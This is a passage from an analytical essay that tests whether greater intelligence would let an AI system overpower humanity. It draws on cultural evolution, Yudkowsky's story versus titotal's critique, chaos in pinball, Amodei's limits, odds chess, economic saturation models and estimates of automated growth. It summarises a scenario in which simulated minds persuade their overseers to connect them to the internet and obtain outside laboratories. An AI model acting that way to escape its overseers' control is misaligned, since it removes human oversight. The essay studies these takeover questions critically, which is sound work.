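In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that humans got ahead of chimpanzees through two steps that can happen only once. We went from having no symbolic language to having one in which people can state and develop theories, and from having no cumulative technology to having technology that people keep improving. He calls these "zero-to-one" differences. A future mind could make physics more accurate or harvest more energy, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no physics at all. Vinding therefore considers it misleading to infer, as people often do, that an AI system much cleverer than humans would stand far above us, as we stand above chimpanzees.

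Vinding adds that both steps happened mostly between early and modern humans, over thousands of years of cultural change. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics if someone had taught them. David Chapman goes further in his web book *Better without AI*, which a reader quotes in a comment on the LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that gave them much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't come from an increase in innate intelligence.

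*The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, gives Chapman some support by noting that until recently, human artefacts weren't obviously more complex than those of species with no cultural learning. But his dates are too late. According to an earlier paper by Boyd and colleagues, people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, while chimpanzees have never left the African tropics. Chapman is right that power has grown enormously while brains have changed little, which is strong evidence that a better brain wasn't the immediate cause.

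One weakness in Vinding's argument is its claim that humans had a zero-to-one advantage over other species. *The origins of human cumulative culture* points out that researchers have found most of the mental features once thought unique to humans in other species, with humans at the upper end of a continuum. If humans originally differed from other species in degree, another difference in degree might also have large effects. A group also doesn't need a zero-to-one advantage to dominate another. In the nineteenth century, European states with steamships and modern guns conquered peoples who had language and cumulative technology of their own.

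New steps from zero to one are also possible. Commenters on the forum post suggest that an AI system could copy itself in seconds or minutes, while training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years. No human has ever been able to copy a trained mind. Vinding would presumably answer that humanity already has many skilled minds that can communicate, and that copying would add more of them.

Vinding also doubts that there is as much room above human ability as people imagine, and uses chess as an example. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings, a beginner has about 300 points and Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882. Estimates put perfect play at around 3,600. The gap between a beginner and the best human is therefore more than three times the gap between the best human and perfection. But chess favors his argument, because it has fixed rules and people have studied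 it for centuries. He grants that it doesn't represent all abilities, and we have no similar estimate of the best possible performance in engineering or politics.

### The threshold reply

In the conversation with Baumann, Gloor answered that only minds above some level can make use of a culture. This fits a wider pattern among animals, in which cognitive ability seems to bring little power over other species until it is great enough for knowledge to accumulate. According to the forum post, chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards but don't dominate them, and leopards quite often kill chimpanzees.

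An invented example shows how a small mental difference could do this. Suppose that two species start with the same number of techniques. Each generation of the first keeps 95% of the techniques it inherits and adds new ones equal to 3%, so the species loses 2% per generation and has about 13% of its starting number after 100 generations. The second species is slightly better at both. It keeps 97% and adds 5%, so it gains 2% per generation and ends up with about seven times its starting number, which is about 55 times as many as the first species has. Almost all of the second species' power comes from inherited techniques, which it has because its members learn slightly better.

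This also answers Chapman's point that power grew while brains stayed the same. Savings can grow for decades at a constant interest rate, and the rate still explains why one account grew while another shrank.

The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested provide some evidence for a threshold. They had grown up around human tools and in close contact with humans who fed and cared for them, yet they rarely copied what they saw. But factors other than intelligence may determine whether a species crosses the threshold. An octopus mother dies too early to teach her young, and in Henrich's model a skill can die out just because a group has too few people. In that model, better minds and larger groups can substitute for each other. If better learners cut α from eight times β to seven, the group can keep the same skill with 616 people instead of 1,674.

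Gloor also claimed that above the threshold, small gains in intelligence bring greater advantages as the culture gets richer. He thought that early culture might have favoured cleverer people, who enriched it further and so made cleverness still more valuable. This is plausible, since a gifted mathematician who could design a turbine today could do little with the same gift in a society without written numbers. The direct evidence is weaker than for the threshold, though, and Gloor's own example of poker shows that the advantage can shrink once everyone has access to the same lessons. Trevithick's case also shows that the person who adds to a culture may not be the one who gains power from it.

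A weaker form of the first premise is still defensible. Cognitive ability, especially the ability to learn from others, is very probably a large part of why humans rather than chimpanzees came to dominate. It doesn't follow that a cleverer mind without a culture would dominate anybody, and the fate of Franklin's crew is a reason not to assume it would. Nor can we use the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees to estimate how much power a given increase in intelligence would bring, because most of that gap comes from what people accumulated afterwards.

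### What a language model inherits

Unlike a castaway, a language model starts out having learned from a large part of what people have written, in far more fields than anyone could study in a lifetime. That writing includes anthropologists' accounts of how the Inuit built snow houses, sewed boots and judged whether ice was safe. One commenter on the *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* post suspects that today's computers and code would not have achieved much in 1950, because there was no internet to learn from. If so, a language model's intelligence is largely a product of human culture.

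A model can also pass on what it has learned more reliably than people can. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak when the people who knew how to build it died. Copying a model's files loses nothing (in Henrich's terms, α is zero), so a single surviving copy preserves everything the model can do.

This inheritance lacks whatever nobody wrote down. Boyd and colleagues report that in many societies older people discourage children's questions and rarely explain why they do things. Children learn by watching and by practising with toy versions of the tools, so much of the knowledge is never put into words. Franklin died despite having a large library on board. The Polar Inuit could presumably have described a kayak but still couldn't build one, and a model may be in the same position with many crafts. Videos could fill part of the gap. A model that can talk to people could also ask those who know,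 as Amundsen did, though skilled people often can't explain exactly what their hands are doing.

Lions had no share in human culture, so every improvement in spears widened the gap between them and humans. An AI system, by contrast, learns from a record that people also have, and people have unwritten skills and workshops as well. To get ahead of humanity as a whole, the system would have to use that shared record better, perhaps by connecting facts from fields that no single person has studied together, or make discoveries of its own and keep them to itself.

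## How far thinking can replace experiment

To get ahead of humanity, an AI system would need to learn things that nobody has written down yet. If it could do this by thinking alone, its lack of a body would matter much less. If it needed experiments, it would have to use its connection to the outside world to obtain laboratories, materials and someone or something to run the tests.

### Three frames of a falling apple

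Yudkowsky thinks that a good enough mind could learn an enormous amount from very little data. He argues for this in *That Alien Message*, a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. Each change carries one bit. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when people have received 4,194,304 bits.

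The bits form a picture of 512 by 256 cells. After years of work, scientists are left with two theories: the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it records a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. Ten years later a second picture starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The third picture shows how the objects' speeds change, which forces a major correction to the equations. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

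Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. Detecting acceleration takes at least three frames, because two frames give only one speed and a third gives another to compare it with.

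Yudkowsky accepts that data limits what anyone can learn. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But repeated halving quickly narrows the possibilities, and a single picture in the story has four million bits. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every theory a computer could run and gives shorter ones more weight, much as Legg and Hutter weight environments. Nobody can carry it out. He thinks people who hear that there is a limit wrongly assume that it must be close to what humans can manage, and he gives the power of a supernova as an example of something limited but still enormous.

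Part of the story also counts against his argument. A planet full of geniuses thought for years but could not choose between two theories until they received 128 new bits of data.

### Many theories for one apple

titotal, a blogger with a PhD in computational physics, wrote a long reply to the claim about the apple. titotal agrees that the first few frames would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the points near its middle move further across the picture than those near its edges, and some markings disappear round one side. A superintelligence could infer from this that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions. After that, the returns diminish quickly, and the 2,001st frame adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

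Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, explains why. For two theories A and B and some data D, it is:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The last fraction is the odds between the theories before anyone sees the data. The middle fraction compares how well the theories predict the data. If they predict it equally well, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many bits the data contains.

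A thousand more webcam videos of falling apples would barely change the odds between Newton's theory that masses attract each other and the theory that everything near the ground accelerates downwards at one fixed rate. Newton's theory implies that gravity is stronger one metre lower down, but only by about three parts in ten million, which a webcam can't detect. titotal lists other theories that fit the videos just as well. For example, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or objects might have an unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground. The correct theory looks far-fetched, because it requires a body outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it.

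Two apples falling side by side attract each other too weakly for a video to show it, so the video could seem like evidence against attraction. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of force in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's was also hard to get. It included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the bending of starlight near the Sun by about 1/2,000 of a degree, which astronomers photographed during an eclipse.

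titotal had asked readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and then revealed that both were computer graphics. The code behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world it was looking at.

The two writers disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims only that the right theory would be among those the mind considers, which is plausible if it already knows the mathematics of curved space. titotal takes him to mean that the mind would also know which theories to believe. An engineer needs to know this too, because a correct theory is not much use without a way to tell it from the countless others that fit the same video.

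titotal also grants that a real AI system would have far more than a few frames to work with, and that it could find the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. A language model does have them, because the measurements made by Cavendish and the eclipse astronomers are in books. The apple is therefore a poor guide to what such a model could work out about known physics, but a better one to questions for which nobody has yet done the right experiment.

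In the rest of Yudkowsky's story, the humans discover that they live in a simulation owned by the senders, who are rather slow-witted aliens. They persuade the aliens to connect them to the internet. They then read the aliens' physics papers, learn more from the experiments than the aliens had, and get laboratories outside the simulation to make what they need. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. Even in a story about the power of thought, the humans rely on the aliens' experiments as soon as they can get access to them.

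### Calculating the result

A mind that knows the relevant laws can often calculate what an experiment would show. For example, engineers simulate the flow of air over a wing before anyone builds it, so they need fewer wind-tunnel tests.

Exact calculation becomes hopeless for matter at the scale of atoms and electrons. A full quantum description of a group of particles needs a number for every combination of states the particles could be in. If each particle has two possible states, n particles need 2ⁿ numbers. Ten particles need 1,024, fifty need about a million billion, and 300, vastly fewer than in a speck of dust, need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

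Greater intelligence can help find ways to avoid the full calculation, though it doesn't shrink 2ⁿ. Chemists use approximations that are very accurate for some materials and poor for others, and they often need an experiment to find out which. A large quantum computer would not have to store all those numbers, but someone would have to build it first. Another shortcut is to learn from existing results. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't follow every electron. It replaces a great deal of new laboratory work, but only because it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades.

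### Twelve bounces

Some events are unpredictable even when the laws are simple and the calculation is easy. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes a ball bouncing between three round disks arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks as long as possible. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

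The ball's path is a matter of school geometry. But because the disks are curved, two balls that arrive very close together strike the surface at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5. After N bounces, an initial error e₀ in the ball's position has therefore become:

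$$e_N \ge \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^{N} e_0 = 5^{N} e_0$$

Suppose we know the starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million, which makes it 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

A superintelligence might design better cameras and launchers, but they would extend the forecast very little. With an initial error of a tenth of a millimetre, the forecast fails after about three bounces. Reducing that error a thousandfold adds about four bounces, and another thousandfold reduction adds about four more. Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best possible precision. This may be too strict, because gravitational-wave detectors can measure mirror movements far smaller than an atom. Even so, a further millionfold improvement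 would add only eight or nine bounces.

Heninger explains that people get good at pinball by avoiding the part of the board where the ball's motion is chaotic. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. A player who could watch the ball and nudge it after every bounce could also control it in the chaotic part. If errors grow fivefold per bounce, Touchette and Lloyd's reasoning implies that log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce would be enough to keep them in check indefinitely. Predicting twelve bounces in advance takes about 28 bits of precision, all of it at the start.

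Chaos is a much bigger obstacle to prediction than to control. A mind that had to plan everything in advance and could not adjust later would fail at pinball, long-range weather forecasting and probably any political scheme with many steps. It would do much better if it could keep observing and correcting, but for that it would need sensors and a means of acting, such as a camera and a flipper in pinball.

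### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, considers how fast science could go with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which is trying to build something of the kind, but he doesn't expect it to transform the world in days. He gives five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

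- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take a certain time to grow, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic or too complex to untangle. Amodei's example is three bodies orbiting one another, whose motion even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than we can.
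- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation uses a minimum amount of energy.

He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow gains little from more cleverness. (Economists have formal models of this, which apply to any scarce physical input.)

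Amodei also rejects the opposite view, that these limits make extra intelligence nearly worthless. He argues that in the long run intelligence "routes around" most of them, with only physical laws staying fixed. Scientists might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they used to learn from live animals, or build a bigger accelerator to get the missing data.

A puzzle shows how this can work. Suppose that one of 1,000 bottles of water is salty, and a salt test takes a week. Someone who tests one bottle at a time will need about 500 weeks on average. A cleverer person numbers the bottles in binary, which takes ten digits, then prepares ten mixtures and tests them all at the same time. The first mixture contains a drop from every bottle whose number has a 1 as its first digit, the second a drop from every bottle with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. After one week, the ten results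 give the ten binary digits of the salty bottle's number.

The clever plan cuts the time from nearly ten years to a week and uses ten kits. A person with 1,000 kits could also have finished in a week, so thinking replaces 990 kits here. The plan still needs all ten kits because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 bottles, which is Yudkowsky's limit of one halving per bit. Thinking also can't shorten the week-long test. The plan relies on knowing that exactly one bottle is salty, but laboratory researchers often don't know how many answers there are or whether their test detects the right thing.

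Amodei is most optimistic about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that such discoveries could come ten times as fast. His reasons are that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill instead of luck, that many successful projects had little money, and that some discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

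These reasons are suggestive at best. Scientists who succeed once tend to get better laboratories and students, which would help them succeed again even if they were no cleverer than their rivals. Part of the 25 years that look wasteful in hindsight went into experiments on how the bacterial system worked. Amodei calls his own predictions guesses.

### Mathematics without a laboratory

Hardly any of the five limits apply to pure mathematics, and AI progress there has been very fast. In mid-2025, AI systems matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, the leading systems were superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). In the preceding few months, AI systems, or people with a great deal of help from them, had solved dozens of such problems.

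Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents solved at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it gave them. The average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by the models OpenAI sells to the public. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A group of mathematicians checked it with several programs and announced the next day that every step was valid.

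A system working on a theorem can in effect do its experiments in software, trying an idea, having a program check it and trying again, all on the same computer. Even a mind sealed off from the outside world could do this, but its theorems would give it no power in that world unless somebody read them.

Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects, and that a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive. Theoretical computer science comes right after mathematics because it deals with abstract machines, and AI systems have produced a series of major results there too. Physics is closer to the inductive end because physicists ultimately need experiments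 to choose between theories that all work on paper. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes) and still failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

One failed attempt is weak evidence, especially since human physicists have failed at the same problem for about a century. But it is what we would expect if the problem can't be solved without more data. Quantum effects on gravity have been too small for anyone to measure, so a superintelligent physicist would be in much the same position as a human one.

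### The queue for the laboratory

In the laboratory sciences, people or machines have to test each idea on real materials. If AI systems make it quicker to come up with hypotheses but each test takes as long as before, testing becomes the bottleneck and untested ideas pile up.

The backlog of untested ideas can grow even while science speeds up. A laboratory that tests twice as many ideas as before will still fall behind if it has five times as many to test. Some of the waiting ideas may not deserve a test, since they take almost no effort to generate.

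A growing queue does make it more important to choose well. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that if scientific reasoning becomes abundant, the hard part will be choosing what to pursue, and that researchers should weigh each idea's plausibility, its cost and how much the result would reduce their uncertainty. In Google's Co-Scientist, for example, AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, but human experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) is more hopeful about fields where progress is limited by the speed of experiments. It argues that AI systems can compare hypotheses with past results on a scale that no individual could match, and so design a better next experiment. As in the puzzle about the bottles, better planning gets more information from each test.

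Laboratories can also automate the testing. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes Ginkgo Bioworks' Cloud Lab, which opened in March 2026. A scientist explains an experiment in ordinary language, and an AI agent immediately quotes a price for running it on the company's automated equipment. Another company, Parallel Bio, is building a laboratory where robots handle liquids and collect data around the clock while biologists focus on designing experiments.

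AI systems have started to direct such work. In 2025, the nonprofit FutureHouse described Robin, a system that proposed experiments and analysed the results while people did the physical work. Robin identified an existing drug as a possible treatment for an eye disease. In early 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 small experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory over six rounds and cut the cost of a common laboratory process by 40%. Inc. Russia reports a similar project in which Anthropic's Claude was linked to a drug company's automated laboratory. In ten weeks, the laboratory made and tested about 1,010 of the variants Claude suggested, and several were more than ten times better than the originals on one of the main measures.

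It is hard to tell from results like these how much of the gain came from the model's ideas rather than the number of tests. Either way, the models needed a thousand tests in one case and 36,000 in the other, rather than reasoning their way to the answer in one step. Robots made it practical to run that many tests.

Automated labs can also misread their results. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials, partly because its software had misread the X-ray measurements. Reasoning faster from those misreadings would only have produced more wrong conclusions.

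### Good advice and unskilled hands

Most laboratories still depend on people, and an AI system that can only talk would have to work through them. The Pistoia Alliance, an association of life-science companies, asked 300 industry leaders where AI was delivering value. R&D World reports that 54% named regulatory submissions and reporting, 21% research analysis, and 13% the automation of workflows and experiments. Only 1% named the wet lab, where people handle physical samples. These shares add up to less than 100%, so each person probably chose one area, and many of the other 99% may also see some value in the wet lab. The order still matches how much of each job consists of text.

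A randomised trial gives more direct evidence on whether advice can make up for missing skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard biology tasks. Some could use the internet and AI models, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core series, compared with about 7% of the group without it, a difference of roughly one person. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

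So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. The trial can't show whether the models gave bad advice, or whether novices couldn't follow good advice or didn't know to ask for it. It is still evidence that the novices lacked more than the written record, since both groups had the internet and nearly everyone failed.

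Experienced technicians would presumably have got more out of the same advice, because they already know what a healthy sample looks like and how hard to shake a tube. A mind that communicates only through text would therefore do best to find skilled people or an automated laboratory. The same applies to chip factories, which also depend on this kind of know-how. The mind might also watch a beginner through a camera and correct each mistake as it happens, but that would be slower than hiring an expert, and the beginner would still need time to practise.

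## How much extra intelligence is worth when resources are fixed

A mind that found skilled people or an automated laboratory would still have a limited number of them to work with. The argument's third premise is that more cognitive ability keeps giving more power, and that these gains don't run out early. Ideally, we would test this by holding an agent's resources fixed, changing only its ability and measuring how much better it does. Chess allows a similar test, because a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting the game without one of the usual pieces.

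### Playing without a queen

Leela Chess Zero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its Elo rating is above 3,600, hundreds of points higher than any human's, according to the VnExpress article *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. In March 2024 it started without one of its knights against the grandmaster David Navara and lost 7–3 in fast games. A version adapted for odds then beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, beat it 4.5–3.5 at knight odds, with an hour on his clock for each game. He won the first two games by locking the pawns together, which left the engine few ways to complicate the game.

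The engine has since improved. Playing without a knight, it beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, 14–2 in a match of blitz games, in which each side has only a few minutes. It also beat him 9.5–4.5 at blitz when it played without a rook. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions of the engine on his home computers, adds in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura drew a match of even faster games when the engine played without a queen.

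In early 2026 he offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in which the engine played without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 games by strong titled players, with three minutes each plus a second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2,700, finished with more wins than losses, scoring 20–14. Players who beat the engine needed more than 70 moves on average.

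Humans do much better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games at rook odds in which the humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while the engine played at blitz speed. The humans' average rating was 2,166, which is strong but well below grandmaster level. The engine won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, for a performance rating of 2,321. That was about 600 points below the 2,909 it had achieved in blitz games at the same odds against some of the world's top 50 players. Everyone who beat it in Jerusalem scored at least 97% on a computer's measure of accuracy.

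Kaufman estimates from the Jerusalem games that a player rated about 2,400 would break even in slow chess against the engine when it starts without a rook. If the engine's rating is 3,600 with all its pieces, the missing rook lowers it by roughly 1,200 points. The figure is rough because engines and humans get their ratings against different opponents. But a player rated 1,200 points higher should normally score about 99.9%, so a single rook can cancel out a very large difference in skill if the weaker player has time to think.

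More calculation doesn't always help the engine either. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that with the older search method, the engine's play at queen odds improved until it was examining about 800 positions per move, then got worse. A deeper search assumes better replies, and a player without a queen loses to good enough replies whatever it does, so the engine had less reason to set traps. A new method that keeps assuming the opponent will make human mistakes added 150 points against people online. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that his team also trained the odds versions on 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically against programs that imitate human players. Part of the engine's strength at odds therefore comes from knowledge of the particular opponents it faces.

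When a chess engine has less material than its opponent, the opponent's best defence is to exchange pieces. Kaufman points out that being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four, so each even exchange helps the side with more material. Exchanges also leave the engine with fewer pieces to set traps with. Skill is worth more when a player has more pieces to use. Even a perfect player can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

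### Why chess may mislead

Even without its queen, the engine starts with 15 of its 16 pieces, so odds chess tests whether intelligence can make up for having fewer resources than an opponent, not for having none. The engine also sees the whole board, knows every rule and can practise hundreds of thousands of times against imitations of its opponents. Someone trying to take over a company couldn't practise that way against its directors. Nakamura had also agreed to play, and he couldn't ask a friend for help, change the rules or switch the engine off, as people could if a real AI system were winning something they cared about.

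In other ways, chess understates the value of intelligence. A player can gain a new piece only by getting a pawn to the far side of the board. Players can't buy more pieces, invent new kinds or recruit their opponent's. Chess results show that superior skill can overcome a large material disadvantage under some conditions, but not how common those conditions are outside the game.

### A formula for saturation

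Economists have a standard way to describe what happens when one input grows and another stays the same. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply it to intelligence to explain why AI researchers and economists expect such different futures. They divide the economy into a physical sector, for work that somebody has to do in person, and an intelligence sector, for work that can be done remotely. A surgeon belongs to the physical sector even though surgery takes a lot of thought.

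Total output Y depends on the two sectors as follows:

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

P and I are the outputs of the physical and intelligence sectors. τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily the physical sector counts. ρ sets how easily one sector can stand in for the other. The sectors are complements if ρ is negative, like a cook and a recipe, and substitutes if ρ is between 0 and 1, like a business trip and a video call.

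Suppose P stays at 1 and the two sectors count equally, so τ is 0.5. If ρ is −1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2I/(1 + I). Raising I from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82. Another tenfold increase adds only 0.16, and Y never passes 2. If ρ is 0.5 instead, output has no ceiling and reaches about 30 when I is 100.

| Intelligence output (I), with P = 1 | Complements (ρ = −1, τ = 0.5) | Kording and Marinescu's baseline (ρ = −0.67, τ = 0.2) | Substitutes (ρ = 0.5, τ = 0.5) |
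|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 8.6 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 10.4 | 266 |
| Ceiling | 2 | about 11 | none |

Kording and Marinescu call the levelling-off "intelligence saturation". In their account, machines, hands and shovels change the world, and intelligence makes those changes useful and reduces wasted effort. Once nothing is wasted, more intelligence can't help. Better software may let a car factory produce more and scrap less, but the factory can't run faster than its machines allow.

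In their baseline, a hundredfold increase in intelligence output still makes the economy more than eight times as large, with no additional physical input. The first tenfold increase raises output slightly more than in the example with substitutes, because the baseline gives the intelligence sector 80% of the weight. Where output levels off therefore depends on τ as well as ρ, and we don't have a good estimate of either. Nobody has directly measured how easily the two sectors can replace each other, so Kording and Marinescu took ρ from research on how easily American manufacturers replace workers with equipment. They chose τ for illustration.

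The model also holds fixed how much the economy gets out of each unit of physical input. A new design can raise that amount, as Trevithick's high-pressure engine did by getting more work out of iron and coal. If an invention doubled what every physical input could do, the ceiling in the table would double too. Kording and Marinescu reply that innovation enters their model indirectly, through a growing stock of AI and a growing share of automated tasks. But both act only on the intelligence sector, so the model leaves out inventions that make physical inputs more productive, such as a better shovel.

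### Evidence from people and early chatbots

Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence that the returns to intelligence are already diminishing. They point to the loose link between individuals' ability and their earnings. They also point to research, where the number of scientists has grown but each contributes less to economic growth. By one estimate, research productivity falls by 8–10% a year. Computers and software added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing power was doubling roughly every two years.

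Some studies of particular tasks and jobs found that chatbots raised productivity by 15–56%, but the effects across whole economies were much smaller. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. In a US survey from late 2024, users reported saving 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% when averaged over users and non-users.

These findings may not carry over far to minds much better than ours. The research figures show the effect of adding more scientists of ordinary ability, not better ones, and a better scientist might find an idea that a thousand more ordinary ones would all overlook. But research productivity may be falling because the easy discoveries have already been made, which would slow down a superintelligence too.

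The chatbot studies are out of date. They measured tools that answered questions while a person did the rest of the job, so the time saved depended largely on how much of the job the person could hand over. Agents can now work on a software project for days. But they still won't save much time for a worker who mostly lifts boxes, and this is the evidence that best supports saturation.

### Machines that build machines

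The main reply to the saturation argument is that physical means don't have to stay fixed. People and machines build factories, and a sufficiently capable AI system could direct machines to build more machines. In the example with ρ = −1, if the physical sector doubles three times, P is 8, and an intelligence output of 100 gives a total of 14.8 instead of 1.98. The total still has a ceiling, but it rises from 2 to 16.

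How much this matters depends on how fast P can grow. Kording and Marinescu treat it as nearly fixed compared with AI. Capital in use in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, doubling about every 20 years. The price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing.

A 2026 estimate of how fast an economy could grow if it needed no human workers gives a very different answer. The method goes back to von Neumann. It starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity used to make steel and the steel used to make machinery. These tables are combined with figures on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, to calculate how fast the industries together could reproduce themselves if they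 reinvested everything they made.

As a simplified example, suppose that $100 of equipment can replace its own worn-out parts and make $79 of new equipment in a year. If the new equipment is immediately used to make more, the stock doubles in about ten and a half months. The estimate gives roughly this rate for a fully automated economy running its factories at the pace of a wartime emergency. Existing economies grow far more slowly, partly because most of their output goes to consumers and partly because growth needs workers, who take two decades to raise.

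The calculation assumes that AI and robots can do every job, that a robot body costs $30,000, and that an ordinary server can replace more than a hundred office workers. At today's wages, a robot working around the clock would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The result doesn't depend much on these prices. If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times the computing power, the economy would still double in a little over two years with factories running as they do now. Doubling would also take around two years if people consumed a moderate share of the output. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes no new technology beyond the automation itself.

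Materials and energy are a more serious problem. Making enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. The economy would then have to switch to other energy sources, and it would grow more slowly if it were fully electric. Critics also doubt that a few hours of battery storage would make solar power reliable. Others expect the supply of advanced computer chips to slow growth, since chip factories are extremely complex and take years to build. The reply is that chips are only a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that planners could order more of them in advance. That may work for the first doubling but no longer be enough by the fourth.

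Consumer demand doesn't set a physical limit on production, since whoever owned the factories could use them to build more factories, or weapons. This answers another objection, that nobody wants to buy a new car every other day.

The biggest uncertainty is the assumption of full automation. If even one essential job in a long supply chain still needs people, growth may slow towards the rate at which people can do that job. The estimate also describes the fastest growth that a suitably equipped economy could sustain. The present US economy has too many shops and offices and too few mines and machine works, and changing this would take several years. The estimate shows that physical resources alone probably don't rule out very fast growth, but it doesn't show that a mind without any factories could acquire its first ones.

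### Research when one step stays slow

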